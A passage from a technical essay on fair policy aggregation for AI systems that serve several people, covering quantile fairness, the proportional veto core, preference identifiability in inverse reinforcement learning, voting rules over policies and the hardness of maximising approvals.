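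The draws must be uniform over the polytope, and choosing the action probabilities uniformly in each state doesn't achieve this. In the single-site example, this shortcut gives the person who wants the site normal a return of at most 1/2 in 25% of draws, compared with 37.5% of draws that are uniform over the polytope. Alamdari and colleagues say only that they draw random policies, so it is not clear which distribution their fitted curves describe.

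Sampling is also least informative about very good policies, which are the ones an aggregation rule is likely to choose. Suppose a problem has one state and ten actions, and a person is rewarded for only one of the actions. Her quantile at a return of $v$ is $1-(1-v)^9$. At $v = 0.75$, about two of 500,000 sampled policies would give her a higher return. Above that return, the estimate depends mostly on the shape of the fitted curve. The problem should be worse in the warehouse simulation, where the polytope has far more dimensions. A designer can detect it by checking the curve against policies optimised for each person.

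### What a ranking of randomised policies contains

Alamdari and colleagues present their method as a way to use ordinal preferences, which record the order of a person's options but not how far apart they are. On an ordinary ballot for the patrol, Ann would write $a$, $c$, $b$ whether the long route was worth 0.6 or 0.1 to her. We can tell which from her ranking of all the points in the triangle. If the long route is worth 0.6, she is indifferent between it and a policy that visits site A with probability 0.6 and site B otherwise. If it is worth 0.1, that probability is 0.1.

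The same comparison works in any occupancy polytope. For each policy, there is exactly one mixture of a person's best and worst points that she likes equally well, and the weight of the best point in that mixture is the policy's normalised return. Her ranking of the whole polytope and her normalised returns therefore determine each other.

So quantiles still depend on strength of preference. They use how much more Ann prefers $a$ to $c$ than $c$ to $b$, and discard only the comparison between her gains and Bob's. Relative utilitarianism needs the same information about each person, but it adds up normalised returns, while the quantile function first transforms each person's returns according to how many policies lie below them. The objection that strengths of preference are too demanding to elicit therefore applies equally to both methods.

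A person's best policy contains much less information than this. Ann's best policy is to always take $a$, whether her rewards for $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1, 0 and 0.6 or 1, 0 and 0.1. But always taking the long route, $c$, has a quantile of 0.6 for her in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

This mistake could change which policy looks fair. Suppose the true value of the long route to Ann is 0.1, but the designer believes it is 0.6. The AI then takes the long route every day, which appears to give Ann and Bob a quantile of 0.6 each, though Ann's is really 0.1. A coin toss between the sites would have raised Ann's quantile to 0.72 and lowered Bob's from 0.6 to 0.42.

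In the polytope, a reward function is a direction, and the best policy is the point that lies farthest in that direction. A corner is the farthest point for a range of directions, so observing an optimal policy at that corner narrows the reward function only to that range. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) sets up inverse reinforcement learning in these geometric terms. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, unless the environment has only one state and two actions, there are always two reward functions that have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently.

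A person's optimal policy thus doesn't determine the scale of her rewards or most of what a quantile depends on. So when Alamdari and colleagues assume accurate reward functions, they set aside measurement error and also assume information that even perfect observation of optimal behaviour would not provide.

### What behaviour can reveal

Mistakes help here, because how often a person picks a worse option shows how much worse it is. A common model, *Boltzmann rationality*, extends the earlier rule for noisy teachers to sequences of choices. Under this model, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards.

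If $\beta = 1$ and Ann directs the patrol herself, she chooses $a$, $b$ and $c$ with probabilities of 49%, 18% and 33% when the long route is worth 0.6 to her. When it is worth 0.1, the probabilities are 56%, 21% and 23%. From her choice probabilities $p_a$, $p_b$ and $p_c$ we can work out its normalised value:

$$\frac{\ln(p_c/p_b)}{\ln(p_a/p_b)} = \frac{0.6\,\beta}{\beta} = 0.6.$$

We don't need to know $\beta$, since it cancels. This is the best argument for methods that ignore the scale of each person's rewards, a scale we can't infer from noisy choices.

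Behaviour also leaves something else open. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that choice probabilities depend only on how the values of the actions within a state differ. For any function $\Phi$ of the state, the rewards

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\mathcal{P}(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

produce the same behaviour as $R$. This transformation, known as *potential shaping*, can make two reward functions look completely different. Fortunately, it has no effect on quantiles. If we multiply the discounted flow constraint for each state by $\Phi(s)$ and add up the results, we find that the extra terms change a person's return by

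$$-(1-\gamma)\sum_s d_{\text{init}}(s)\,\Phi(s),$$

which is the same for every policy. A Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour therefore reveals her entire ranking of policies, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves.

The proof assumes that the model of her behaviour is right. The same paper shows that a wrong value of $\beta$ never changes the inferred ranking, but that this isn't guaranteed for any other kind of error. Suppose Ann follows the model with $\beta = 1$ and values the long route at 0.6, except that half the time she forgets it exists. She then chooses it 16% of the time and site B 22%. An algorithm that doesn't allow for forgetting infers a value of about −0.31 for the long route. It therefore ranks the long route as her worst option, and the route's quantile for her falls from 0.6 to 0.

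Ann's forgetfulness is fairly ordinary. In a more general analysis, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that very mild errors in the behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. Quantiles don't protect against this, because the error distorts the ranking of policies, not just the scale of the rewards.

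Evidence about preferences from one environment may also be misleading in another. Suppose that opening a gate floods a field with probability 0.1, and that a farmer's behaviour reveals that opening it is worth 0.1 to her on average. She might value a flood at 1 and a dry field at 0, or a flood at 0 and a dry field at 1/9. If a new gate raises the probability of a flood to 0.5, opening it is worth 0.5 in the first case and about 0.06 in the second. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that any change in the transition probabilities can make the inferred reward function arbitrarily misleading, unless we know more about the true one. A change in the discount factor can do the same in all but trivial environments. This matters for policy aggregation because people often form and reveal their preferences in other environments before they share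 an AI, and because the model assigns everyone the same discount factor, which may not be their own.

Observing a person in several environments narrows down which reward functions she could have. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that knowing her noisy policy under two different discount factors, or under sufficiently different transition probabilities, can determine her rewards up to an additive constant. (The scale is determined too because the model takes the amount of noise as known.) According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an experimenter who can design the environments freely needs only a small number of them to remove the ambiguity that comes from observing too little. But few designers of a reservoir controller could test every farmer on a series of invented reservoirs.

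Asking people what they prefer may be easier than observing them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) finds that a person's ranking of lotteries over whole runs determines her returns up to a positive affine transformation, while her ranking of individual runs can leave more undetermined. For the patrol, we could ask Ann whether she prefers the long route to a lottery that sends the patrol to site A with probability 0.5 and to site B otherwise, then adjust the probability after each answer. Ten answers would locate the value of the long route to within 0.001. The warehouse simulation has 1,458 rewards to determine, and Ann would have to compare lotteries over long sequences of inspections and incidents, so her answers would probably be much less reliable than the method requires.

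## Fairness guarantees: the proportional veto core and quantile fairness

A quantile measures how good a policy is for one person. To choose a policy for everyone, we also have to decide how much each person is entitled to. Alamdari and colleagues borrow two answers from social choice theory. The *proportional veto core* lets larger groups of people who agree rule out more policies. *Quantile fairness* guarantees everyone the same minimum quantile, regardless of how many others share their preferences.

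### Veto power in proportion to numbers

Moulin (1981), in *The proportional veto principle*, proposed that any given percentage of voters should be able to veto roughly the same percentage of candidates. A group can't veto a candidate just by disliking it. Its members must all prefer the same set of other candidates, and the smaller the group, the larger this set has to be. With $m$ candidates and $n$ voters, a group $T$ blocks a candidate if all its members prefer the same

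$$m - \lceil m\,|T|/n \rceil + 1$$

candidates to it, where the brackets mean rounding up. The proportional veto core contains the candidates that no group blocks. *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) restates Moulin's result that the core is never empty and never contains a candidate that more than $n/m$ voters rank last.

If the candidates are the three pure choices in the patrol example, Ann ranks them $a$, $c$, $b$, and Bob ranks them $b$, $c$, $a$. A single voter can block a candidate only if they prefer both of the others to it, so Ann blocks $b$ and Bob blocks $a$. Together they could block the long route, $c$, only if they both preferred the same other option to it. No such option exists, so only $c$ survives.

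The requirement that the group prefer the *same* candidates is essential, because people who can't agree on a replacement shouldn't be able to veto a compromise together. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) considers a stronger version without this requirement, in which each member may have different candidates in mind, and gives a counterexample with exactly Ann's and Bob's rankings. Ann still vetoes $b$ and Bob still vetoes $a$, but together they now also veto $c$, because Ann prefers $a$ to $c$ and Bob prefers $b$ to $c$, so no candidate is left.

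However, a ballot with three options leaves out mixtures of those options. Ann and Bob would still rank the three the same way if the long route were worth only 0.1 to each of them. The long route would therefore still be the only option in the core, even though a coin toss between the sites would give each of them 0.5 on average.

Chaudhury, Murhekar and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Federated Learning via the Proportional Veto Core*, replace the number of candidates with a volume. They study federated learning, where several parties, such as hospitals, train one model together without sharing their data. Alamdari and colleagues apply the same definition to the occupancy polytope. For a small number $\varepsilon$ between 0 and $1/n$, a group $T$ blocks a policy if the policies that all its members prefer to it take up at least

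$$1 - \frac{|T|}{n} + \varepsilon$$

of the volume. So 60% of the people can block a policy if they all prefer the same 40% of policies to it, plus the margin $\varepsilon$.

In the patrol example, to block a policy alone, Ann must prefer slightly more than half of all policies to it. A coin toss between the two sites has a quantile of 0.417 for her, so she prefers 58% of policies to it and can block it. Bob can block it too. The long route has a quantile of 0.6 for each of them, so each prefers only 40% of policies to it and cannot block it alone. They cannot block it together either, because no policy is better for both, so the long route is in the core. If the long route were worth only 0.1 to each of them, its quantile would be 0.1 and either could block it.

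The core also contains policies other than the long route. A quantile of one half corresponds to a return of 0.548. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the core shrinks to the Pareto optimal policies that give both people at least that return. These policies take the long route on at least 91% of days and spend any remaining days at one of the two sites.

### Cutting off the worst policies in turn

To find a policy in the core, Alamdari and colleagues use an algorithm by Chaudhury and colleagues. The people take turns, and each removes the part of the remaining polytope that is worst for them, with a volume of

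$$r = \frac1n - \frac{\varepsilon}{n+1}$$

of the original polytope. Since returns are linear, each removal is a flat cut. It adds one condition of the form $J_i \ge v_i$, and a binary search over $v_i$ finds the cut with the right volume. What remains is always a polytope. After $n$ cuts, its share of the original volume is $1 - nr = n\varepsilon/(n+1)$, which is small but positive.

Every remaining policy is in the core. To see why, suppose that a group $T$ blocks a remaining policy $d$, and let $B$ be the set of policies that all its members prefer to $d$. When a member of $T$ made a cut, $d$ was still available and survived. The member therefore removed only policies that were no better for them than $d$, and none of these is in $B$. So $B$ doesn't overlap with the pieces that the group's members removed, and these pieces don't overlap with each other. But their volumes add up to at least

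$$\Big(1 - \frac{|T|}{n} + \varepsilon\Big) + |T|\,r \;=\; 1 + \varepsilon\Big(1 - \frac{|T|}{n+1}\Big),$$

which is more than 1, since $T$ has at most $n$ members. They can't all fit into the polytope, so no group blocks $d$.

The last step is to choose the remaining policy with the highest sum of normalised returns. This policy is Pareto optimal, because a policy that dominated it would give everyone at least as much, and so would satisfy all $n$ conditions and have a higher sum. The sum has only a minor role here, but the returns must still be normalised, or the scale of people's rewards would again affect the choice.

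The result depends on who goes first. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is tiny and Ann makes the first cut. She removes every policy that gives her a return below 0.548. These policies make up about half the triangle. Bob then removes almost all of the other half, leaving only a small region around his favourite remaining policy, which takes the long route on 91% of days and visits site B on the rest. Ann gets a return of about 0.55 and Bob gets about 0.63. If Bob goes first, their returns are swapped. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the leftover region is large enough to include the long route, and the last step selects it.

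Ann and Bob's positions are symmetrical, so neither the order nor a technical margin should decide who gets more. *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) points out that voting by successive vetoes inherently treats voters unequally. A random order would give Ann and Bob equal chances, but one of them would still do worse than the other.

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) show that without the margin, at $\varepsilon = 0$, the core can be empty when there are infinitely many options. Number the options 1, 2, 3 and so on, give option $k$ a weight of $1/2^k$, and suppose that everyone prefers higher numbers. Whichever option we pick, everyone prefers the next one, so the core is empty. The paper's method looks for core members by sampling options, and they prove that for any positive $\varepsilon$ the core takes up at least a share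 $\varepsilon$ of the options by weight. In an occupancy polytope everyone has a best policy, so the core can't be empty for this reason, and the margin mainly gives the algorithm some room for error.

But the margin can leave very inefficient policies in the core. Suppose an environment has one state and ten actions, and fifty people all want the same action. A policy that takes this action half the time gives everyone half the reward they could get. Only 0.2% of policies take it more often, because most of the volume in a high-dimensional policy space is far from the corners. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, even all fifty people together can't block the policy.

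This example contradicts a remark by Alamdari and colleagues that every policy in the core is $\varepsilon$-Pareto optimal. They call a policy $\varepsilon$-Pareto optimal if no other policy gives everyone a return at least $\varepsilon$ higher, and here another policy gives everyone 0.5 more. The remark is true under the definition used by Chaudhury and colleagues, which requires that the policies that dominate the chosen one take up at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the volume. The algorithm is unaffected because its last step always returns a policy that is Pareto optimal in the ordinary sense.

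### What the core guarantees to individuals and groups

Applied to groups of one person, the definition implies that everyone's quantile is at least $1/n - \varepsilon$, which Chaudhury and colleagues call *rankwise proportionality*. For two people, this is a strong guarantee and nearly the best possible, since two people with opposite preferences along a line can't both have a quantile above one half. For a thousand people, it only means that each person likes the policy at least as much as the worst 0.1% of policies.

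The core guarantees much more to groups whose members agree. If a share $\alpha$ of the people have the same preferences, every policy in the core has a quantile of at least about $\alpha$ for them. Chaudhury and colleagues extend this to people who only roughly agree. If the group members' quantiles for each policy are all within $\delta$ of each other, then, barring ties, every policy in the core has a quantile of at least $\alpha - 2\varepsilon - 3\delta$ for each member.

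In the earlier example, sixty of the hundred people want site A visited and forty want site B visited. If there is no long route, a person's quantile is the share of days on which the patrol visits their site. The sixty can block any policy that visits site A on less than about 60% of days, and the forty can block any policy that visits site B on less than about 40%. This leaves only policies that split the days 60 to 40, give or take $\varepsilon$. Maximizing the sum of rewards would instead send the patrol to site A every day.

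Chaudhury and colleagues used ranks because, in federated learning, it can be impossible to guarantee each participant any fraction of the best utility they could get. In their example, the models lie on a line from 0 to 1. One participant values only models very close to 0 and the other only models very close to 1, so every model is worthless to at least one of them. This problem doesn't arise for policies, because they can be mixed. If the AI averages the occupancy measures of everyone's favourite policies, each person's normalised return is at least $1/n$. In the patrol example, this average is the coin toss, which gives Ann and Bob 0.5 each. The coin toss is still outside the veto core, because the long route makes policies available that are better for both of them.

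When people have little in common, the core excludes much less. *Computing the proportional veto core* shows that if many voters rank the candidates at random, the core contains half the candidates on average. The paper calls this unreasonably large, but also restates Moulin's result that no smaller set is possible if veto power depends only on a group's size and the set must never be empty. The core is therefore better suited to ruling policies out than to choosing one.

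### The same quantile for everyone

Quantile fairness comes from the problem of dividing objects that can't be split, such as the contents of a house among heirs. If two heirs inherit only a painting, they can't each receive half of the total value. Babichenko, Feldman and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Division via Quantile Shares*, suggest that each heir compare her bundle with a random one, which contains each object with probability $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of heirs. A division is *$q$-quantile fair* if every heir finds her bundle at least as good as the random one with probability at least $q$. They ask whether some fixed $q$ is achievable for any number of heirs and objects, however the heirs value combinations of objects.

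No $q$ above $1/e \approx 0.37$ is always achievable. If there are $n-1$ objects and $n$ heirs, someone gets nothing, and a random bundle is empty with probability $(1-1/n)^{n-1}$, which approaches $1/e$ as $n$ grows. Babichenko and colleagues prove that $q = 1/(2e) \approx 0.18$ is always achievable if a version of the Erdős matching conjecture holds. The conjecture, which is unproven, concerns how large a family of sets can be without containing $n$ sets that don't overlap. It matters here because a fair division needs $n$ such bundles, each acceptable to a different heir. If the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its objects, they prove a guarantee without the conjecture, but it is only about $0.14/e \approx 0.05$ when there are many heirs.

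For policies, Alamdari and colleagues require that $F_i(J_i(\pi)) \ge q$ for every person $i$, and they prove without a conjecture that $q = 1/e$ is always achievable. They describe this as twice as good as the bound for objects, but *Thinned Quantile Shares are Universally Feasible* (Jain, Mizgerd and Ravichandran, 2026) has since raised the conditional bound for objects to $1/e$ as well. The remaining advantage for policies is that the proof doesn't depend on a conjecture. The 2026 paper's unconditional result for objects uses a weaker standard of comparison, a random bundle that contains each object with probability $c/n$ for some small $c$, such as 1/250.

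### Why 1/e is always possible

The policy that achieves $1/e$ for everyone is the *centroid* of the occupancy polytope, the average of all the points in it. For each person, the policies that are no better than the centroid lie on one side of a flat cut through it. In 1960, Branko Grünbaum proved that any such cut leaves at least a share

$$\Big(\frac{d}{d+1}\Big)^d \;\ge\; \frac1e$$

of the volume of a convex body on each side, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The centroid's quantile is therefore at least $1/e$ for everyone.

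The worst case for Grünbaum's inequality is a cone that we cut parallel to its base. At a distance $h$ from the tip, the volume of the slice is proportional to $h^{d-1}$, so most of the cone is near the base. If the tip is at $h=0$ and the base at $h=1$, the centroid is at

$$\frac{\int_0^1 h\cdot h^{d-1}\,dh}{\int_0^1 h^{d-1}\,dh} = \frac{d}{d+1}.$$

The part between the tip and the cut is a smaller copy of the cone, scaled by $d/(d+1)$ in every direction, so its share of the volume is $(d/(d+1))^d$. This is 4/9 for a triangle and 27/64 for a tetrahedron, and it falls towards $1/e$ as the dimension $d$ grows. The rest of the proof uses the Brunn–Minkowski inequality to show that no convex body gives a smaller share than a cone. We used the same inequality earlier to show that the density of returns has a single peak.

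The same centroid works for any number of people because Grünbaum's inequality covers every direction at once. Three people who each strike out the worst 36% of policies for them cannot eliminate everything, even though their shares add up to 108%. They could if they were free to strike out any policies, but linear returns force each of them to make a flat cut, and no flat cut that removes less than $1/e$ of the volume reaches the centroid. The regions they remove must therefore overlap. Babichenko and colleagues interpret their own problem in a similar way, with each heir submitting a list of unacceptable divisions and all the lists having the same maximum length.

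The economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff used this geometry in 1988 to study elections in which each voter has an ideal point in a space of possible policies and prefers proposals closer to it. They showed that if the ideal points are spread over a convex region with a concave density, no proposal can win a 64% majority against the average ideal point. When the density is uniform, this follows directly from Grünbaum's inequality, which caps the opposing majority at $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%. The points in their theorem are voters, and a cut separates supporters from opponents, whereas in policy aggregation the points are policies and each person makes their own cut.

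### Is 1/e the best possible guarantee?

If an environment has $\ell$ pairs of a state and an action, its polytope has at most $\ell - 1$ dimensions. Alamdari and colleagues therefore state the guarantee as

$$q = \Big(\frac{\ell-1}{\ell}\Big)^{\ell-1}.$$

They also claim that it is tight, meaning that for every $\ell$ there is an environment where no policy gives everyone a higher quantile. The claim is true, but the example in their proof doesn't establish it.

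The example is the earlier case with a single state and one person for each of the $\ell$ actions, who gets a reward of 1 for that action only. Under any policy, the AI takes some action with probability at most $1/\ell$, so at least one person has a return of at most $1/\ell$. Alamdari and colleagues then calculate that a share $((\ell-1)/\ell)^{\ell-1}$ of policies give this person *at least* $1/\ell$. But their definition of quantile fairness counts the policies that give a person *at most* as much as the chosen one. The highest quantile that everyone can have is therefore

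$$1 - \Big(\frac{\ell-1}{\ell}\Big)^{\ell-1}.$$

With three actions, this is 5/9, above the supposed limit of 4/9. The centroid, which takes each action a third of the time, achieves 5/9 for all three people. As the number of actions grows, the value approaches 0.63 rather than 0.37.

Changing the sign of the rewards repairs the proof. Suppose person $i$ loses 1 whenever the AI takes action $i$ and is indifferent between the other actions. Under any policy, the AI takes some action with probability at least $1/\ell$. For the person who dislikes that action, every policy that is no better also takes it with probability at least $1/\ell$. The policies that do so form a copy of the polytope scaled by $(\ell-1)/\ell$, so their share of the volume is $((\ell-1)/\ell)^{\ell-1}$. With three actions, no policy can therefore guarantee all three people a quantile above 4/9, as claimed.

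Alamdari and colleagues give the same proof, with the same rewards, in the NeurIPS proceedings version. Their proof that $1/e$ is achievable also bounds the policies on the wrong side of the cut, but the result still holds because Grünbaum's inequality applies to both sides.

The repaired example also shows that high quantiles are harder to guarantee for everyone when people want to avoid different actions than when they want different actions. If ten people each want a different one of ten actions, such as a patrol on their own street, the centroid gives everyone a quantile of 0.61. If each wants to avoid a different action, such as one that brings noise to their street, no policy can give all ten a quantile above 0.39.

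The difference between goods and chores is far greater when they can't be split. Babichenko and colleagues show that no fixed quantile is achievable for indivisible chores. With one chore and $n$ people, whoever has to do it gets their worst possible outcome, and a random division is that bad for them with probability only $1/n$. An AI can spread an unwanted action over time or choose it at random, so the $1/e$ guarantee also covers things people want to avoid.

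### From the centroid to the max-quantile rule

The centroid is enough to prove that a fair policy exists, but it's usually a poor policy to follow because it depends only on the environment, not on the reward functions. With a single state, it chooses actions uniformly at random. In the patrol example, it gives Ann and Bob a quantile of 0.474 each, and the long route dominates it.

The centroid does even worse when people agree. If everyone wants the same one of ten actions, it gives them a tenth of the return they could have. Their quantile is still 0.61, because most policies take this action even less often. A guaranteed quantile of 0.37 can therefore guarantee very little return. It protects people from policies that are bad compared with random ones, which can themselves be very bad.

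Alamdari and colleagues therefore look for the policy whose lowest quantile is as high as possible, which we call the *max-quantile rule*. Their algorithm tests one value of $q$ at a time. It first converts $q$ into the return that each person would need, $F_i^{-1}(q)$, and then checks whether any point $d$ in the polytope satisfies

$$\langle d, R_i\rangle \ge F_i^{-1}(q) \quad\text{for every person } i.$$

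These conditions are all linear, so this is a linear programme, which standard software solves in polynomial time. A policy that works for some $q$ also works for every lower $q$, so a binary search finds the highest $q$ for which a policy exists. In the patrol example, the search begins as follows.

| Value of $q$ | Return that Ann and Bob each need | Does a policy exist? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.548 | yes |
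| 0.75 | 0.684 | no |
| 0.625 | 0.613 | no |
| 0.5625 | 0.581 | yes |
| 0.594 | 0.597 | yes |

The search converges on $q = 0.6$, and the policy is to take the long route every day. The hard part is converting $q$ to returns, which requires estimates of the volumes.

Many policies may reach the highest $q$, particularly if one person's situation limits it and everyone else could do much better. Alamdari and colleagues choose the one with the highest sum of returns, which is Pareto optimal for the same reason as before. But maximizing the sum doesn't protect the second-worst-off person. Raising the second-lowest quantile next, then the third-lowest, and so on, would fit the rule's aim better. Alamdari and colleagues do this for the egalitarian rule in their experiments, but with returns instead of quantiles.

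### When the two guarantees conflict

For two people, the veto core's guarantee of about one half for each is stronger than $1/e$. With three or more people, $1/e$ is the better guarantee for a person with no allies, but the max-quantile rule's choice does not depend on how many people share a preference. If nine people want site A visited and only Bob wants site B visited, the rule still selects the long route every day, because nine identical conditions in the linear programme have the same effect as one.

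Under the veto core, the nine can block any policy with a quantile below about 0.9 for them (a return of 0.8), because they make up 90% of the people. Bob alone can block any policy with a quantile below about 0.1 for him (a return of 0.245). Ignoring the margin $\varepsilon$, the core contains the policies that take the long route on 41% to 50% of days and visit site A on the rest. None of them gives Bob a quantile above 0.15, so no policy in the veto core in this example gives everyone the $1/e$ that quantile fairness guarantees.

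The veto core seems right in this case. Moving from the long route to an even mixture of the long route and site A raises nine people's returns from 0.6 to 0.8 and lowers Bob's from 0.6 to 0.3. Bob could object that his site matters far more than theirs, but neither guarantee depends on how his gains compare with other people's.

The max-quantile rule is more attractive when people object to different things. Suppose there are a thousand actions and a thousand people, each of whom dreads a different action. Large groups can then rarely agree on enough better policies to block any policy. As a result, the core allows the AI to take one person's dreaded action almost seven times as often as it would under the max-quantile rule, which takes every action equally often.

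We could also combine the two ideas by choosing the policy in the core with the highest minimum quantile. With nine people against Bob, this gives the even mixture of the long route and site A. With Ann and Bob alone, it gives the long route. The result doesn't depend on anyone's place in the order. But this rule is hard to compute, because the algorithm that cuts the polytope in turn finds only a small part of the core, and describing all of it means considering every possible group. A thousand people can form about $10^{301}$ groups. Chooi and colleagues can determine the whole core in polynomial time for a finite list of policies, so a designer could apply the combined rule to a sample of policies, though the sample might miss the best ones.

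## Voting rules over policies

The veto core and quantile fairness set minimum standards for a policy. A voting rule instead scores every option and picks the one with the highest score, so there is always a winner, though sometimes more than one option ties for first.

### From ballots to volumes

On an ordinary ballot, *plurality* gives one point to each person's favourite option, and *k-approval* gives one point to each of a person's top $k$ options. The *Borda count*, the rule implicit in RLHF, gives $m-1$ points to a person's favourite of $m$ options and one point fewer for each place down, so the last gets 0.

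Suppose Ann and Bob vote on the three pure choices in the patrol example, where both rank the long route, $c$, second. Plurality ties $a$ and $b$ with one point each, 2-approval elects $c$, and the Borda count ties all three with two points each.

Alamdari and colleagues carry the three rules over to policies by replacing ranks with quantiles:

- Under plurality, a person approves a policy only if no policy gives them a higher return.
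- Under *α-approval*, person $i$ approves a policy $\pi$ if $F_i(J_i(\pi)) \ge \alpha$, so plurality is the case $\alpha = 1$.
- The Borda score of a policy is the sum of everyone's quantiles, $\sum_i F_i(J_i(\pi))$.

| Policy | Plurality | 0.9-approval | 0.6-approval | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $a$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Half $a$, half $c$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 |
| Always $c$ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.20 |
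| Half $a$, half $b$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |

The Borda count now picks the long route because the volumes reflect how good the route is, not just that it ranks second. If the route were worth only 0.1 to each person, its score would be 0.2, and the coin toss between the sites would win with 1.44.

The result of approval voting depends on $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.9$, a person approves only policies that give them a return of at least 0.8. Ann's and Bob's returns never add up to more than 1.2, so no policy can get approval from both. At any $\alpha$ up to 0.6, both approve the long route.

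Approval also leaves many ties. At $\alpha = 0.9$, always visiting site A gets one approval, and so does an even mixture of $a$ and $c$, which is much better for Bob. Alamdari and colleagues break ties by the highest sum of returns, which selects the mixture or its mirror image. The tie-break matters more as $\alpha$ falls, and at $\alpha = 0$ it alone determines the choice. As in the veto core algorithm, the returns in this sum must be normalised.

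### How the Borda count treats a minority

Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no subgroup strongly objects to. That fits the example of Ann and Bob, where the two sides are equal in size, but it can fail when one side is larger. If nine people want site A visited and only Bob wants site B visited, the policy always $a$ has a Borda score of 9 and the long route has 6. The long route wins only while neither side has more than 60% of the people. Above that share, the majority's preferred policy wins and the minority's return drops from 0.6 to 0.

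In the earlier case with sixty people for site A, forty for site B and no long route, a policy that visits site A with probability $p$ scores $60p + 40(1-p)$. This score is highest when $p = 1$, so under the Borda count the patrol goes to site A every day, as it did when the rewards were added up.

Chooi and colleagues offer some evidence in the rule's favour. They measured the smallest margin $\varepsilon$ at which each voting rule's winner belongs to the proportional veto core. Among the standard rules they tested, the Borda count needed the smallest margin and plurality the largest, both for synthetic preferences over written statements and for a public collection of real preference data. But a policy that needs only a small margin can still be the worst one for a small minority. With nine people against Bob, for example, any margin above 0.1 puts always $a$ in the core, although Bob ranks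 it last.

### Why approvals are hard to maximise

Approvals are easy to count on an ordinary ballot, but finding the policy with the most approvals among infinitely many is *NP-hard*. This means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it could be used to solve, also in polynomial time, every problem in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. Such an algorithm exists only if P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

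For plurality, Alamdari and colleagues start from the *maximum independent set* problem, which is to find the largest set of vertices in a graph with no edge between any two of them. They turn the graph into an environment by making every vertex a person and every edge a state in which the AI must side with one of the two people at its ends. The next state is random whatever the AI does. People get a reward of 1 whenever the AI sides with them.

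A person approves under plurality only if the AI always sides with them in each of their disputes. Two people who share an edge can't both approve, so the approvers form an independent set. Conversely, the AI can side with all the members of any independent set, since no two of them are in dispute. The largest number of approvals therefore equals the size of the largest independent set.

Suppose five people sit in a ring and each has a dispute with both neighbours. At most two of them can approve of the same policy. If the AI always sides with the first and third, the second person, who sits between them, gets nothing. If it instead settles every dispute by coin toss, everyone gets half of their best return and a quantile of one half, but nobody approves.

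Independent sets are hard even to approximate. Alamdari and colleagues conclude from a theorem by Johan Håstad that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee $1/n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ of the maximum number of approvals from $n$ people, for any fixed $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. David Zuckerman's 2006 result on the same problem strengthens this to $1/n^{1-\varepsilon}$. Optimising for one person guarantees one approval, which is at least $1/n$ of the maximum, so no efficient algorithm does much better than that in the worst case.

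For approval with $\alpha$ above 7/8, the starting point is *MAX-2SAT*, the problem of setting variables to true or false so that as many clauses as possible hold, given a list of clauses such as "$x$ or $y$" and "$x$ or not $z$". Each variable becomes a state with the actions "true" and "false", and the next state is again random. Each clause becomes three people, one for each way of satisfying it. For "$x$ or $y$", one person wants both true, one wants only $x$ true and one wants only $y$ true.

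Let $v$ be the sum of the probabilities that the AI takes a person's preferred action in her two states. As in the earlier example, her quantile is 7/8 at $v = 1.5$. If $\alpha > 7/8$, she approves only if $v > 1.5$, which requires both probabilities to be above one half. Setting each variable to its more likely value therefore gives a truth assignment that satisfies the clause of each person who approves. Any two of a clause's three people disagree about at least one variable, so at most one of them approves. Conversely, an assignment that satisfies a clause gives one of its three people her best policy. The maximum number of approvals therefore equals the maximum number of clauses that can be satisfied at once.

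The argument fails at exactly 7/8. If the AI always sets $x$ to true and sets $y$ to true half the time, two of the three people have $v = 1.5$ and approve.

### Closing the gap down to 1/e

The problem is easy for $\alpha$ up to $1/e$, because everyone approves of the centroid. Alamdari and colleagues leave the range from $1/e$ to $7/8$ open, but a small change to their construction shows that the problem is hard there too.

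For $\alpha = 0.6$, we add a state with the actions "on" and "off", and a bloc of people who care only about this state and want "off". They approve if the AI chooses "off" with probability at least 0.6. If the bloc outnumbers everyone else, a policy with the most approvals must satisfy it. We also give every clause person a reward of 4 for "on". Her return is now $v + 4p$, where $p$ is the probability of "on", and a quantile of 0.6 requires a return of 3.4. The bloc keeps $p$ at or below 0.4, so she gets at most 1.6 from the new state and needs $v \ge 1.8$. The rest of the proof works as before. For other values of $\alpha$ above one half, a different reward for "on" has the same effect.

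This version fails for $\alpha$ below one half, because tossing a coin in every state gives everyone a quantile of one half. The new state then needs more actions, and every action but one needs a large bloc of people who dread it. The variables' states need the same number of actions, half of which count as "true". The dreaded-action example for quantile fairness showed that if every action has someone who dreads it, then for any fixed quantile above $1/e$, no policy can give everyone that quantile once there are enough actions. Satisfying all the blocs therefore makes the remaining action too likely for anyone who mainly dreads that one. If the clause people's loss from that action is set correctly, they again approve only when they get nearly everything they want in their own two states. Approval is therefore NP-hard for every fixed $\alpha$ above $1/e$, the same threshold above which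 there is no guarantee that everyone can approve.

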